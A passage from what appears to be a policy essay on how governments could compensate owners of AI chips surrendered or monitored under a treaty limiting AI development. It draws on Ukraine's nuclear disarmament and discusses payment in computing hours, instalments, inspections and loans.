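A university or a company that ran its own AI systems might prefer computing hours to cash, because it could keep working without buying new equipment. A cloud company would want the right to sell the hours to its customers. A lender would normally prefer money, so in-kind payment for a mortgaged chip would need the lender's consent or some cash to repay the loan.

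The data centre would also need enough working chips, and the rules would have to keep allowing the owner's kind of work. If the international technical body later ordered the facility to shut down, the unused hours would be worthless. Ukraine did not face that risk with fuel it had already received. An owner would need a promise that the government would buy back unused hours at a fixed price, and the promise would be worth most if the money were already set aside.

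A promise of 18,400 hours is also different from a promise of $23,000 worth of computing. If rents fell, the owner would do better with the fixed sum, because it would buy more hours. If restrictions on production made chips scarce, the hours would be worth more. The treaty or contract would have to specify either hours or dollars, as well as the type of chip, since a newer chip can do much more computing in an hour.

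States could receive computing time too. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a MIRI author, describes access to nuclear power as "sort of compensation" for countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft similarly suggests that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage countries to join. Such access would suit a country with few chips of its own, but it would not compensate a company elsewhere that had lost its cluster.

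### Paying in instalments

A company with many chips could hand them over in batches, as Ukraine did with its warheads, and the government could pay for each batch before the company sent the next. Chips are easy to count and divide, and the government would never owe the company for more than one batch.

Even a small remainder of chips could be dangerous. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach this limit in about 12 days, and 100 in about four months. A company that had handed over 99 per cent of 100,000 chips could therefore still break the ban in under two weeks. Handing over chips in batches would work only if inspectors monitored or switched off those not yet handed over. The owner could then refuse to release the remaining chips, but could not use them freely in the meantime.

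The timetable would also be much tighter. Ukraine took more than two years to send its warheads, while the draft text gives countries 120 days to consolidate their clusters. An appendix to the draft gives small owners more time. Authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Instalments would fit this slower schedule for small clusters better than the 120-day limit.

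Large data centres that stayed in place could receive regular payments instead. The draft requires countries to update their registers of chips at least every 90 days, so a government could compensate owners for lost income each time inspectors confirmed that the chips were present and following the rules. Payments would stop if chips went missing. Owners would keep their bargaining power because they would still have something the government wanted, which avoids the problem Ukraine faced after its last train of warheads had left.

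Owners in a country with reliable courts may not need instalments to protect themselves, since they can sue for payment after giving up their chips. Instalments would matter more between countries. For example, the United States and China could reduce their forbidden uses of chips in equal steps, with each checking the other's facilities before taking the next step.

Ukraine's uranium lost almost none of its U-235 while the governments argued, but an H100 with a five-year life loses about $520 in value every month. If payment depended on a chip's value at handover, owners would have a reason to hand chips over quickly. If the price was fixed in advance, they could keep renting out their chips and still collect the full sum later, so a fixed price would need a deadline.

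### Who could advance the money?

The $60 million that the United States advanced to Russia would buy 3,200 H100s at the depreciated price of $18,750 each. A rich government or an international development bank could lend money to a country that wanted to buy chips from small owners. The country could repay the loan from the rent those chips earned in a monitored data centre.

On the assumptions above, such a loan would only just be safe. Three years of steady rent are worth about $23,000 per chip, enough to repay $18,750 with interest at 10 per cent. But if rents fell by 20 per cent a year, the income would be worth $17,700, and the lender would be about $1,000 short on each chip. A lower purchase price would protect the lender but make owners less willing to sell.

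Alternatively, the loan could pay only for moving chips and installing monitoring equipment. It would then be much smaller, and owners could repay it from chips they still owned and used. That is closer to the 1994 advance, which paid for Russia's work and not for the uranium.

An advance would not work for chips that stayed switched off or were sent to be destroyed, because they would earn nothing to repay it. Somebody would have to give their owners the money outright, as the United States did when it paid to dismantle missiles in Ukraine. The draft funds the coalition's regular budget from contributions by its leading members, initially the United States and China, but does not assign the cost of buying chips to that budget. If each country had to compensate its own chip owners, the countries with the most chips would pay the most, and a poorer country might need help before it could afford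 to join.
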